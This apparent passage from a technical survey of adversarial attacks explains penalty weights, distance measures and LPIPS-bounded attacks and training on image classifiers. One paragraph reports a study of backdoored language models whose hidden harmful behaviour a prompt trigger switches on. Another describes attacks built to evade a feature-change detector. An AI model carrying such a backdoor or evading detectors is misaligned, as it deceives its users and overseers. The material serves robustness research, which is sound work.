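| Hinge, allowance 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.207 | B |

A penalty therefore limits a perturbation's size only relative to the gradient. Multiplying the score by 10 changes none of the network's answers, but the gradient grows to 14.14. The squared penalty at λ = 4 then allows a perturbation of length 1.77 instead of 0.177, so the attack succeeds. The hinge penalty at λ = 2 no longer limits the perturbation at all. A hard bound of 0.5 gives the same perturbation before and after the rescaling.

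The threshold for the hinge also depends on the norm. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, to first order, the most an attack can gain within a bound ε is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. For the gradient (1, 1, 0), λ must therefore exceed 1 for a hinge on the L1 norm, 1.414 for L2 and 2 for L∞. A weight of 1.5 would keep the perturbation within the bound for L1 and L2, but not for L∞.

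### Tuning the weight

Gradients differ from input to input, so a suitable λ differs too. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tune it separately for each image. They minimise the distance plus c times an attack loss, so their c acts as 1/λ. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. They therefore search for the smallest c that works:

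1. Run the attack with the current c.
2. If it fails, raise c, which lowers λ and makes distance cheaper.
3. If it succeeds, lower c and look for a smaller perturbation.
4. Keep the smallest successful perturbation found.

In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one they found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. But their main comparison used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

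The choice of attack loss matters as much as the search. With an unsquared distance, the perturbation can only start to grow if λ is below the length of the gradient. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is nearly flat when the classifier is confident. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A λ low enough for the perturbation to start growing is therefore about half a million times too low near the adversarial example, and the search overshoots. They got much better results with a loss based on the difference between the class scores before the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

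Their preferred loss also stops falling once the classifier is wrong. In the small example, this means that only the reduction in the score down to zero counts. Any λ below 2 then gives a perturbation of 0.354 at the optimum, whereas the uncapped loss gives 0.707 at λ = 1. Gradient descent can still miss this optimum when λ is very low, because its first steps reduce the attack loss without accounting for distance.

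Using one weight for a whole test set would be a poor substitute for the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across examples, a factor of 65,536, and was often higher for adversarially trained models. A fixed weight can therefore bias a comparison of models. If an adversarially trained model has flatter gradients, a fixed λ gives it smaller perturbations than a model without that training, and it will look more robust than it would if the perturbations were the same size. A tester who fixes λ should at least report the resulting perturbation sizes.

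A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for attacks and defences, stops once c exceeds an upper limit. Before counting an image as robust because the search failed, the tester should check whether the search reached this limit.

To find the strongest attack within an allowance, rather than the smallest successful one, the search adjusts λ according to the perturbation's size. Laidlaw and colleagues use a hinge penalty, start at λ = 0.01 and multiply λ by ten after any round that ends outside the allowance. After five rounds, they project any perturbation still outside the allowance back into it. In the small example with an allowance of 0.5, λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would all let the perturbation grow too large, while 10 would bring it back within the allowance. Their faster version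 raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single run and skips the projection. It can produce examples outside the allowance, so they use it only for training.

Rony and colleagues avoid repeated runs by adjusting the weight at every step. They put the weight on the attack loss, so it rises while the classifier is still right and falls once the classifier is wrong. They smooth the adjustments with a running average because the raw ones produce spikes that make the search unstable. On one handwritten digit, this reduced the perturbation's final L2 size from 2.13 to 1.71.

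A minimum-norm search can also work without λ. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, as *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, shrinks the hard bound after each success and widens it after each failure. Suppose that in the small example the bound starts at 0.5 and changes by 20% each time, and the attack finds the best perturbation within each bound. The attack succeeds at 0.5 and 0.4, fails at 0.32, and succeeds again at 0.384. If the changes then get smaller and smaller, the bound approaches 0.354.

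None of these methods guarantees the smallest perturbation on a real network. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that different minimum-norm attacks, or different settings of one attack, may give different results for the same sample. Taking the smallest result from several attacks gives a better estimate of the minimum, though the true value may be smaller.

For training, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) recommends the opposite approach, using the same schedule of λ for every sample. It argues that a fixed λ limits how quickly the loss can rise with the budget, and that training on minimal perturbations does not protect a model against larger ones.

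### Measured effects of the weight

The clearest recent measurements of λ's effect come from attacks that penalise changes to inputs. *FABLE* (2025) attacks weather-forecasting networks, aiming to produce a chosen forecast in one region. It penalises changes to the data's wavelet coefficients, which describe the data at several scales. When λ rose from 0 to 10⁻⁵, three measures of how far the altered data departed from the original or from realistic patterns fell by factors of about 8 to 19, while the attack's error in the targeted region rose only from 0.38 to 0.46. At λ = 10⁻³ the alterations were smaller still, but the error reached 2.05, which ruined the attack.

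*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty with a hard bound. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 16/255 and is also penalized by λ times the largest change. Adding the penalty to a standard attack with momentum left the success rate about the same (44.19% against 42.86%, averaged over eight classifiers). But it reduced LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a trained network's activations, by 31%.

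The penalty usually did not reduce the largest change, since some pixel values still reached the bound. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer did so with the penalty, which would explain why the images looked cleaner by most measures. They also tried shrinking the bound instead, which gave a lower success rate at comparable image quality. Penalties on the L2 and L1 norms gave similar success rates (44.58% and 42.44%) but smaller improvements in LPIPS.

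The success rate stayed highest for λ between 0.5 and 3 and fell sharply at higher values. These numbers can't be reused as they are in another attack, because Dai and colleagues multiply λ by the number of pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, their setting of 2.4 is an actual weight of about 361,000. Hidden layers also vary in width, so any report of λ has to state how λ was scaled.

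### Distances and their blind spots

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

The L1 norm gives more weight to many small changes than the L2 norm does. Changing one activation by 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. Changing 100 activations by 0.1 each still gives an L2 size of 1 but an L1 size of 10. An L1 penalty therefore favours perturbations concentrated in a few activations, while an L2 penalty favours spreading them out. Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations, just as a budget does. If we make the activations 100 times larger without changing the network's answers, a squared L2 penalty needs a λ 10,000 times smaller to have the same effect. Neither norm measures whether any input can produce the perturbation.

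Cosine distance compares directions:

$$D_{\cos}(z,z')=1-\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|_2\,\|z'\|_2}.$$

Cosine distance is zero whenever one vector is a positive multiple of the other, so rescaling adds no penalty. In the small example, halving all the activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), with a cosine distance of zero and a score of −0.5. The class flips, and no value of λ can prevent it. Cosine distance makes more sense when g first normalises the length of its input, because rescaling then does not change g's output either.

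A model can behave differently even when its activations have high cosine similarity. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) studied language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The averaged activations of ordinary answers and of a crude hostile reply had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Yet the activations of identical harmful replies, given with and without the trigger, could have a similarity close to 0 or even −1. A few very large activations shared by all inputs might explain the similarity above 0.99, because they would dominate the cosine.

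Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is not symmetric, so a paper has to state which distribution comes first. Probabilities are never negative and sum to one, whereas activations can be any numbers, so the tester first has to turn them into distributions. A common way is the softmax,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

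Adding the same constant to every activation leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 from each activation in the small example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and a score of −0.5, which flips the class even though the KL divergence is zero. When one activation is very large, changes to the small ones also barely affect the softmax. If the activations were (1, 1, 20), lowering the first two by 1 would give a divergence of about four billionths. This is a serious weakness in layers with the massive activations that Fahradyan and colleagues describe. The softmax is a more natural choice for class scores and attention weights, where the network applies it anyway.

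Another way is to treat the clean and perturbed activations as the means of two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ². The divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|z-z'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is the squared L2 distance with a different weight. Choosing σ = 0.1 is the same as multiplying λ by 50. In the small example, a nominal λ of 1 would then give a perturbation of length 0.014 instead of 0.707. Such a penalty may sound more principled than a squared distance, but it behaves in exactly the same way. It adds something new only if each activation gets its own variance, in which case changing an activation that rarely varies costs more.

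Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. This bound prevents infinite values, but it also means that the penalty hardly limits the perturbation once the clean and perturbed output distributions are far apart. If an attack reduces a classifier's probability for class A from 99% to 1%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.637. Reducing the probability further to 0.01% raises the divergence only to 0.665, while the KL divergence from the clean to the perturbed output doubles from 4.5 to 9.1.

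The total penalty never exceeds 0.693λ either. In the small example at λ = 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 gains 0.707, which is more than the largest possible penalty. With λ = 10, the gain still exceeds the largest possible penalty once the length passes about 4.9. A gradient search that starts at the clean activations might not get that far, but the penalty still doesn't limit the size of the optimal perturbation.

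### Penalising activations, outputs or inputs

The effect of a given penalty weight λ depends on where the tester measures the distance. Suppose an attack on the small example edits the input x = (1, 1), with a squared L2 penalty at λ = 1. If the penalty applies to the input, the best input change is μ = (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the class. If it applies to the activations, the best input change is μ = (−0.167, −0.167), and the score stays positive at 0.167. The activations move further than the input, so penalizing their movement restricts the attack more.

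A penalty on the input is appropriate when a person has to see the same picture or hear the same words, but it doesn't prevent large changes at the hidden layer. Penalizing the activations limits those changes, though two inputs with similar activations can still look quite different. Attacks that edit a decoder's code often need a penalty on the decoded pixels, because a small change to the code may visibly alter the picture.

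Penalising activations is useful when something other than a person compares them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) considers an attacker who has to fool a classifier and also a detector that checks whether an input's features have changed. The attacker maximises

$$\ell(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big],$$

where x₀ is the clean input and C measures the change in the features. The detector has a secret setting b, so the attacker averages the penalty over the settings that seem likely. A low penalty here means that the detector is unlikely to notice the change, whether or not a person would.

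A penalty on the output works against an attack meant to change that output. In the small example, penalising the squared change in the score at λ = 1 leaves the score at exactly zero, on the boundary. Such a penalty makes sense for outputs the attacker wants to preserve, such as the answers to unrelated questions.

### Divergence terms that do not limit the attack

A divergence in an attack's formula may serve some other purpose than keeping the perturbation small. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, train a generator that encodes an input as a random code u, decodes the code into a perturbation and combines it with the input. The training loss has three parts:

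$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\Delta(x_i,x_i')+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(u)\big)\Big).$$

𝓛_c is positive while the classifier is still right, Δ is the distance between the original and the altered input, and p is a fixed Gaussian distribution, the prior. (The printed equation has a minus sign in front of λ, which would reward large changes, but the text describes both terms as penalties.)

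The KL term compares the codes with the prior, not with the clean input's activations. It keeps the codes from collapsing to a single point, so the generator can produce varied attacks. The KL term could be zero even if the decoder turned the codes into large perturbations, and only Δ prevents that. Because λ multiplies both terms, a tester who raises it to get smaller changes also pushes the codes closer to the prior. On film reviews, Bose and colleagues found that a higher λ led to fewer altered words and fewer successful attacks, but this experiment can't separate the effects of the two terms.

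Another version of the attack used a deterministic autoencoder, which produces one fixed code per input. On small colour pictures, it fooled the classifier more often than the version with random codes on the images used to train the generator (97% against 92%), but less often on new ones (67% against 81%). This fits the idea that random codes help the attack generalise, though the two versions differ in more than the KL term.

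Other attacks increase the divergence on purpose. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, keep an autoencoder's code within a Euclidean distance ε of the original and maximise the difference between the decoded images. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) adds the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs to the loss that its attack maximises, also within a hard bound. The formula comes from a training method that reduces the same divergence, so the term's sign depends on whether it is used for attack or defence.

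Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, do this with hidden layers. They attack models that answer questions about videos, and they change only the sound. One of their objectives is the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed activations,

$$\operatorname*{Mean}_{l,\,i}\;\cos\big(\tilde z_{l,i},\;z_{l,i}\big),$$

where z and z̃ are the clean and perturbed activations at layer l and position i in the sequence. The attack drives this similarity down. The limit on the perturbation is a separate step that clips each value of the added sound to ±ε.

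Pushing the activations away from their clean values did not reliably change the answer. In a test of the model VideoLLAMA2 on everyday videos, applying this objective across all 28 layers flipped 15.13% of the originally correct answers. Applying it to only the first ten layers flipped 32.85%, and to only the last ten, 2.62%. Applying it instead to the output of the audio encoder, before the language model, flipped 89.12%. On videos of musical performances, with a perturbation trained on such videos, the objective across all layers flipped 55.32%. A large distance at a hidden layer is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer, and the tester still has to run the whole model to check the answer.

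Hussain and colleagues say their encoder attack causes low perceptual distortion, with an LPIPS of 0.08 on spectrograms. But they also measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 decibels, which means the distortion had about one and a half times as much energy as the original sound.

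## Measuring closeness by a network's own activations

The Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) distance, which Dai and colleagues reported for images and Hussain and colleagues for spectrograms, compares activations instead of pixels. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018, after finding that distances between a classifier's activations agree well with people's judgements of which images look alike. An attack can limit such a distance instead of the pixel changes, so pixels may change freely as long as the activations stay close to those of the clean input.

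### The steps of LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance between two images as follows:

1. Run both images through a trained classifier and record the activations of several layers. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, these are the outputs of the first five ReLUs, the steps that replace negative numbers with zero.
2. At each position in a layer, the activations form a list with one number per channel. Scale every such list to an L2 length of 1.
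3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the layers into one long vector φ(x) and take the L2 distance,

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. So d² is twice the previous section's cosine distance, averaged over positions and summed over layers. AlexNet's activations are never negative at these points, so each of the five layers adds at most 2 to d², and d cannot exceed √10, or about 3.16.

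Like cosine similarity, LPIPS is unaffected by rescaling a layer's activations. An attack can rarely exploit this fully in a real network, because halving one layer's activations seldom halves the next layer's.

Different versions of LPIPS give different distances. The original multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements. As written in *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023), it also adds up squared differences without taking the square root. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights and take the root, so a distance of 0.5 on their scale would be 0.25 without the root.

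### A budget on activations

In the threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the classifier f misclassifies x + μ and d(x, x + μ) ≤ ε, with no separate limit on changes to pixel values. Moving an object's edge by a pixel or tinting the whole picture can change many pixel values by a lot but the activations only a little. An L∞ limit of 4/255 would forbid both changes.

The tester chooses which network supplies φ. If it is the classifier under attack, Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded. This tests the hidden layers with realisable perturbations only, because the activations can change only by a limited amount and in ways that some image produces. Some training methods keep the limit on the activations but don't require an image that produces them. If φ comes from another network, the attack is externally bounded. The distance then only estimates how similar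 the images look, and the attacked classifier's own activations can change by any amount.

An external network is fairer for comparing models, because a self-bounded attack measures distance with each model's own activations. If training makes a model's normalised activations twice as sensitive to pixel changes, the same ε allows pixel changes only about half as large, and the model may look more robust for that reason alone. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet in all their main evaluations.

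### The projected attack

Projected gradient descent needs the best step of a given size and a way back into the allowed region. Under an L∞ budget both take one line of code, but under LPIPS both are hard. For a small change μ, the vector φ moves by about Jμ, where J is the Jacobian of φ, so the best step of size η solves

$$\max_{\mu}\;\nabla^{\!\top}\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\mu\|_2\le\eta ,$$

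where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. At the best step, the gradient of the objective is a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so JᵀJμ is a multiple of ∇. Scaling the solution to size η gives

$$\mu^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla}{\|J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla\|_2}.$$

In the small example J is the matrix W. With −s as the loss and plain L2 distance between activations, without the normalisation,

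$$\nabla=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad (J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla=\begin{pmatrix}-1/3\\-1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the last vector by W gives (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3), which has length 0.816, so the best step for η = 0.5 is μ = (−0.204, −0.204). This step lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.092, and the class stays A.

The network is linear, so no other input change within the budget does better. The smallest input change that brings the score to zero is (−0.25, −0.25), which moves the activations by (−0.25, −0.25, −0.5), a distance of 0.612. A free perturbation needs to move them only 0.354, because it can leave the third activation unchanged. With a budget of 0.5, a free attack would therefore find a failure that no input change within that budget can cause.

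Here the step happens to lie along the gradient. If the score were x₁ − 0.5, the gradient would involve only x₁, but the best step would be (−0.408, 0.204), because raising x₂ partly cancels the change in the third activation and leaves more of the budget for lowering x₁. A step along the gradient would lower x₁ by only 0.354.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ is a 150,528 by 150,528 matrix with about 22.7 billion entries, so computing and inverting it is impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues use conjugate gradients, a method that solves JᵀJv = ∇ using only products of JᵀJ with vectors. To get each product, they shift the image slightly along v, measure how φ changes, and backpropagate the result. They stop after five rounds, which gives an approximate solution, though in the small example the first round gives the exact solution.

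The attack rescales v so that φ moves by η, adds it to the image, and projects the image back if it is outside the bound. One projection method, based on Newton's method, follows the gradient of the distance back to the bound and usually takes two or three steps. The other shrinks the whole change to the image by bisection, keeping its direction. With five conjugate gradient iterations and three projection iterations, each step of the externally bounded attack reportedly takes 13 forward and 13 backward passes, compared with one of each for ordinary PGD.

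### The Lagrangian attack

The other attack replaces the constraint with a hinge penalty:

$$\max_{\mu}\;L(f(x+\mu),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x+\mu)-\varepsilon\big).$$

L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The attack starts from the image plus a little random noise and searches over λ as the previous section described. Within each round, it repeats these steps:

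1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the pixels and scale it to length 1.
2. Nudge the image in that direction and measure how fast the LPIPS distance grows.
3. Move as far as needed to cover a distance η in LPIPS. Over the round, η falls from ε to a tenth of ε.

In the small example, an input change lowers the score by at most 0.816 for each unit that the activations move. With ε = 0.5, the attack exceeds the bound in the rounds at λ = 0.01 and 0.1. At λ = 1 it stops at the bound, with the same μ as the projected attack. A free perturbation needed a higher λ.

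Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, which they had trained to resist such attacks. They set ε to 0.5 when measuring distance with AlexNet and 0.25 when measuring it with the classifier, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Network measuring distance | Newton projection | Bisection |
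|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | The classifier | 49.7% | 43.3% |
| Projected | AlexNet | 28.7% | 45.2% |
| Lagrangian | The classifier | 53.8% | 39.6% |
| Lagrangian | AlexNet | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The choice of network matters most. A tester who ran only self-bounded attacks would report at least 39.6% accuracy for a model that an AlexNet-bounded attack reduces to 2.4%. Some of this gap may come from the budgets, since 0.25 and 0.5 are only roughly equivalent. The projection method also matters. Changing it moves the accuracy under the projected AlexNet-bounded attack from 45.2% to 28.7%. Neither method gives the stronger attack in every case, so it is safer to run both and keep the lower accuracy.

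### What people noticed

A small LPIPS distance is useful as a budget only if people don't notice the changes it allows. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then answered whether the images were the same. One was a natural photograph and the other an adversarial version of it. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each, with about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

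The average AlexNet distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Distances from a normally trained ResNet-50 correlated nearly as strongly. Even distances from an untrained network with random weights correlated better than L2 distance between pixels. However, the correlation was computed from averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS ranks individual images equally well.

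Changes made under the same budget also differed in visibility. At ε = 0.5, participants noticed 9% of the projected attack's changes and 27% of the Lagrangian attack's. They noticed 11% of the changes at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. Against a baseline of 4.1%, the 27% rate suggests that some of the Lagrangian attack's changes were visible, though Laidlaw and colleagues describe its images as imperceptible.

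Later papers give LPIPS values for familiar changes to images, probably using the original version of the distance. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), saving an image as a near-lossless JPEG gives 0.006, cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074, and an attack at 8/255 gives 0.067 on average. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports averages of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. A tester who used the budget of 0.5 with the original version would permit the average attack at 32/255, which is far from subtle. *RAID* presents a low LPIPS only as evidence of low measured distortion, and doesn't claim that people can't see the change.

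### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues also used their attack for training. Perceptual adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image within the LPIPS budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x+\mu)\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\mu),y\big)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. They approximate the inner maximum with the faster version of the Lagrangian attack. They hoped that a broad set of similar-looking images would protect a model against kinds of attack it had never met in training.

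Their 2020 test used five such attacks: L2 and L∞ perturbations, changes to JPEG coefficients, small spatial distortions and recolouring. An image counts as correct against the union only if the classifier withstands all five. The table gives accuracies on the 100 ImageNet classes. The L∞ column uses a budget of 4/255, and the last column shows accuracy under the Lagrangian attack bounded by AlexNet.

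| Training | Clean images | L∞ attack | Union of five | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Training on perceptual attacks bounded by the model's own activations gave 32.5% accuracy against the union of attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. It lowered accuracy on clean images, and L∞ training remained better against L∞ attacks. No model exceeded 2.4% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack.

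When closeness is measured by the model's own activations, the model could, in principle, lower its training loss by making those activations more sensitive. This would shrink the set of images within the budget without making the model more robust. The result against the five other attacks, none of which uses the model's own distance, suggests that this did not happen to any great extent.

The gain depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with a budget of 0.5 gave 21.9% accuracy against a union of four attacks. Lowering the budget to 0.4 gave 4.9%, and keeping it at 0.5 but adding the projection step gave 5.8%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the second drop to a smaller effective budget, since training without projection lets some images exceed the limit. Training directly on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 21.4% and took about four times as long.

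### Small changes that fool the distance

A neural network computes LPIPS, so an attacker can target the distance itself. Ghazanfari and colleagues looked for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that moved the activations as far as possible. These changes raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all the images in their ImageNet-100 validation set. Ghazanfari and colleagues took 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues as the point where people notice a difference.

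This result is weaker because the human study doesn't establish 0.5 as a threshold and the two papers define the distance differently. Participants in that study also noticed 39% of L∞ changes at 8/255, and a change of 0.05 is larger, at almost 13/255. The changes may therefore be easier to see than Ghazanfari and colleagues assume when they call them nearly imperceptible.

Their other test avoids this problem because it relies on human choices. In the BAPPS dataset, people saw an image patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. For distortions made by neural networks, LPIPS scored 83.5% for agreement with these choices. When Ghazanfari and colleagues perturbed one of the distorted versions by up to 8/255, the score fell to 68.4%.

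To fix the distance, they retrained the channel weights on perturbed images and left AlexNet unchanged. The new distance, R-LPIPS, scored 83.0% on the same unperturbed patches and 74.8% on the perturbed ones. When they bounded the Lagrangian attack with R-LPIPS instead of ordinary LPIPS, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the two perceptually trained classifiers fell from 2.1% and 9.8% to 0.0% and 0.2%. The bound was 0.5 both times, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller values for the same pixel changes, so 0.5 probably allowed larger changes. A human study would be needed to tell whether using R-LPIPS produced better-hidden attacks or just allowed more visible ones.

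If a distance overstates a change that people can't see, a robustness test leaves out some attacks it should include. This seems to have mattered little in practice, since the Lagrangian attack also succeeded on nearly every image where an L2 or spatial attack did. If the distance understates a visible change, an attack can count as a success when a person would reject it. The Lagrangian attack is prone to this error because it optimises directly against the distance, which may be why people noticed its changes three times as often as the projected attack's at the same budget.

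### Repairs that change the encoder

Retraining only the channel weights was a weak defence. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) measured how closely several distances' rankings of distorted images matched human quality scores. The rank correlation for ordinary LPIPS fell from 0.893 on unperturbed images to 0.239 under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, at 8/255. For R-LPIPS, it fell from 0.858 to 0.266.

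Their own training method raised the correlation under attack to 0.532 for LPIPS and 0.597 for BiRQA, a new quality measure. A perturbation can slightly lower an image's quality, which makes the original human score a poor training label. The method therefore leaves half of each batch unperturbed and penalises the model when it rates a perturbed image outside the range set by the unperturbed images with the nearest human scores.

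In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) got stronger results by retraining the network that produces the activations. They started from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and trained its image encoder on perturbed images. They tested distances on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that people compared by features such as pose, colour and number of objects. The attack changed the reference image by at most 4/255.

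| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

DreamSim, which combines three large image encoders tuned on human choices, was almost as accurate as possible on clean images but lost accuracy under attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it made CLIP match human judgments more closely even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training leads the encoder to rely on more meaningful features.

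BAPPS is the more relevant test for limiting an attack, because it covers blur, noise and similar distortions of a single picture. Under attack, even the best distance in the comparison by Croce and colleagues, another version of robust CLIP tuned on NIGHTS, matched human judgments on BAPPS only 30.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A distance that measures differences in pose and content well may still be a poor limit on pixel noise.

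LPIPS can also be inaccurate without an attack. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) found that doubling the image resolution lowered the rank correlation of one version of LPIPS with human scores from 0.757 to 0.661, so a budget calibrated at one size may not suit another. In *CHROMA* (2026), noise of equal power in red, green and blue values gave very different LPIPS distances depending on the colour space in which it was added. Some difference is reasonable, because people see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness, but an attacker can exploit any colour changes that LPIPS underestimates.

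Saini and colleagues propose a distance that uses activations from the first block of a vision transformer, weighted by how strongly they affect the network's output. The weights come from averaging JᵀJ over images, where J is the Jacobian from those activations to the output, and need no human labels. The distance did better than LPIPS and DreamSim on four databases of distorted images, and its main term's correlation barely changed when the resolution doubled (0.850 against 0.845).

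The measure is also insensitive to small changes in most of the directions in which an image can change, as Saini and colleagues derive themselves. Its main term keeps 64 numbers for each patch of 588 pixel values, so at least 89% of these directions leave it unaffected to first order. That may be harmless for ordinary blur or compression, but an attacker can search those directions for one that changes the classifier's answer. A second term compares the network's final outputs, but it is also negligible for very small changes.

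Dai and colleagues report nine measures of how visible an attack is. Some compare the attacked image with the original, some judge the attacked image alone, and others compare whole sets of images. The researchers also vary the pixel budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plot visibility against success rate. At a fixed budget, stronger attacks looked worse than weaker ones, but at the same success rate they looked better by almost every measure because they needed smaller budgets.

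### A separate limit for each neuron

LPIPS adds all the activation changes into one number, so a few neurons can move a long way if the rest stay still. In 2022, Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, gave each neuron its own limit, based on how its activation varies over the training images. Let C_i(z_i) be the share of training images on which neuron i has an activation of at most z_i. The attack may move the neuron's rank in that distribution by at most ε:

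$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(z_i)-\varepsilon,\,0)\big)\;\le\;\tilde z_i\;\le\;C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(z_i)+\varepsilon,\,1)\big),$$

where z̃_i is the perturbed activation. Suppose that a neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.1. From a clean value of 0, it may move between −0.25 and 0.25. From a clean value of 2, it may fall to 1.16, because few images have values in that range. The limits grow and shrink with the activations, which avoids the scale problem of fixed budgets.

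The rule is loose at the extremes. It lets a neuron already in the top 10% of its distribution rise to the highest value seen in training, and in the example with a normal distribution it sets no upper limit.

The placement of the limits in the network also matters. Xu and colleagues measure activations just before a ReLU because it sets all negative values to zero, so changes among them cannot be measured after it. In networks with shortcuts around a layer, they apply the limits where the branches rejoin, because limiting only one branch left the other free and produced unnatural images. They usually take the limits from a separate network, VGG16, which makes the attack externally bounded.

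To keep each neuron inside its interval, they add a penalty of

$$10^5\,r_i^{200},$$

where r_i is the fraction of the allowed distance that the neuron has used. At 90% of the distance the penalty is 0.00007, and at 99% it is about 13,400. Unlike a hinge, this penalty rises steeply just inside the bound.

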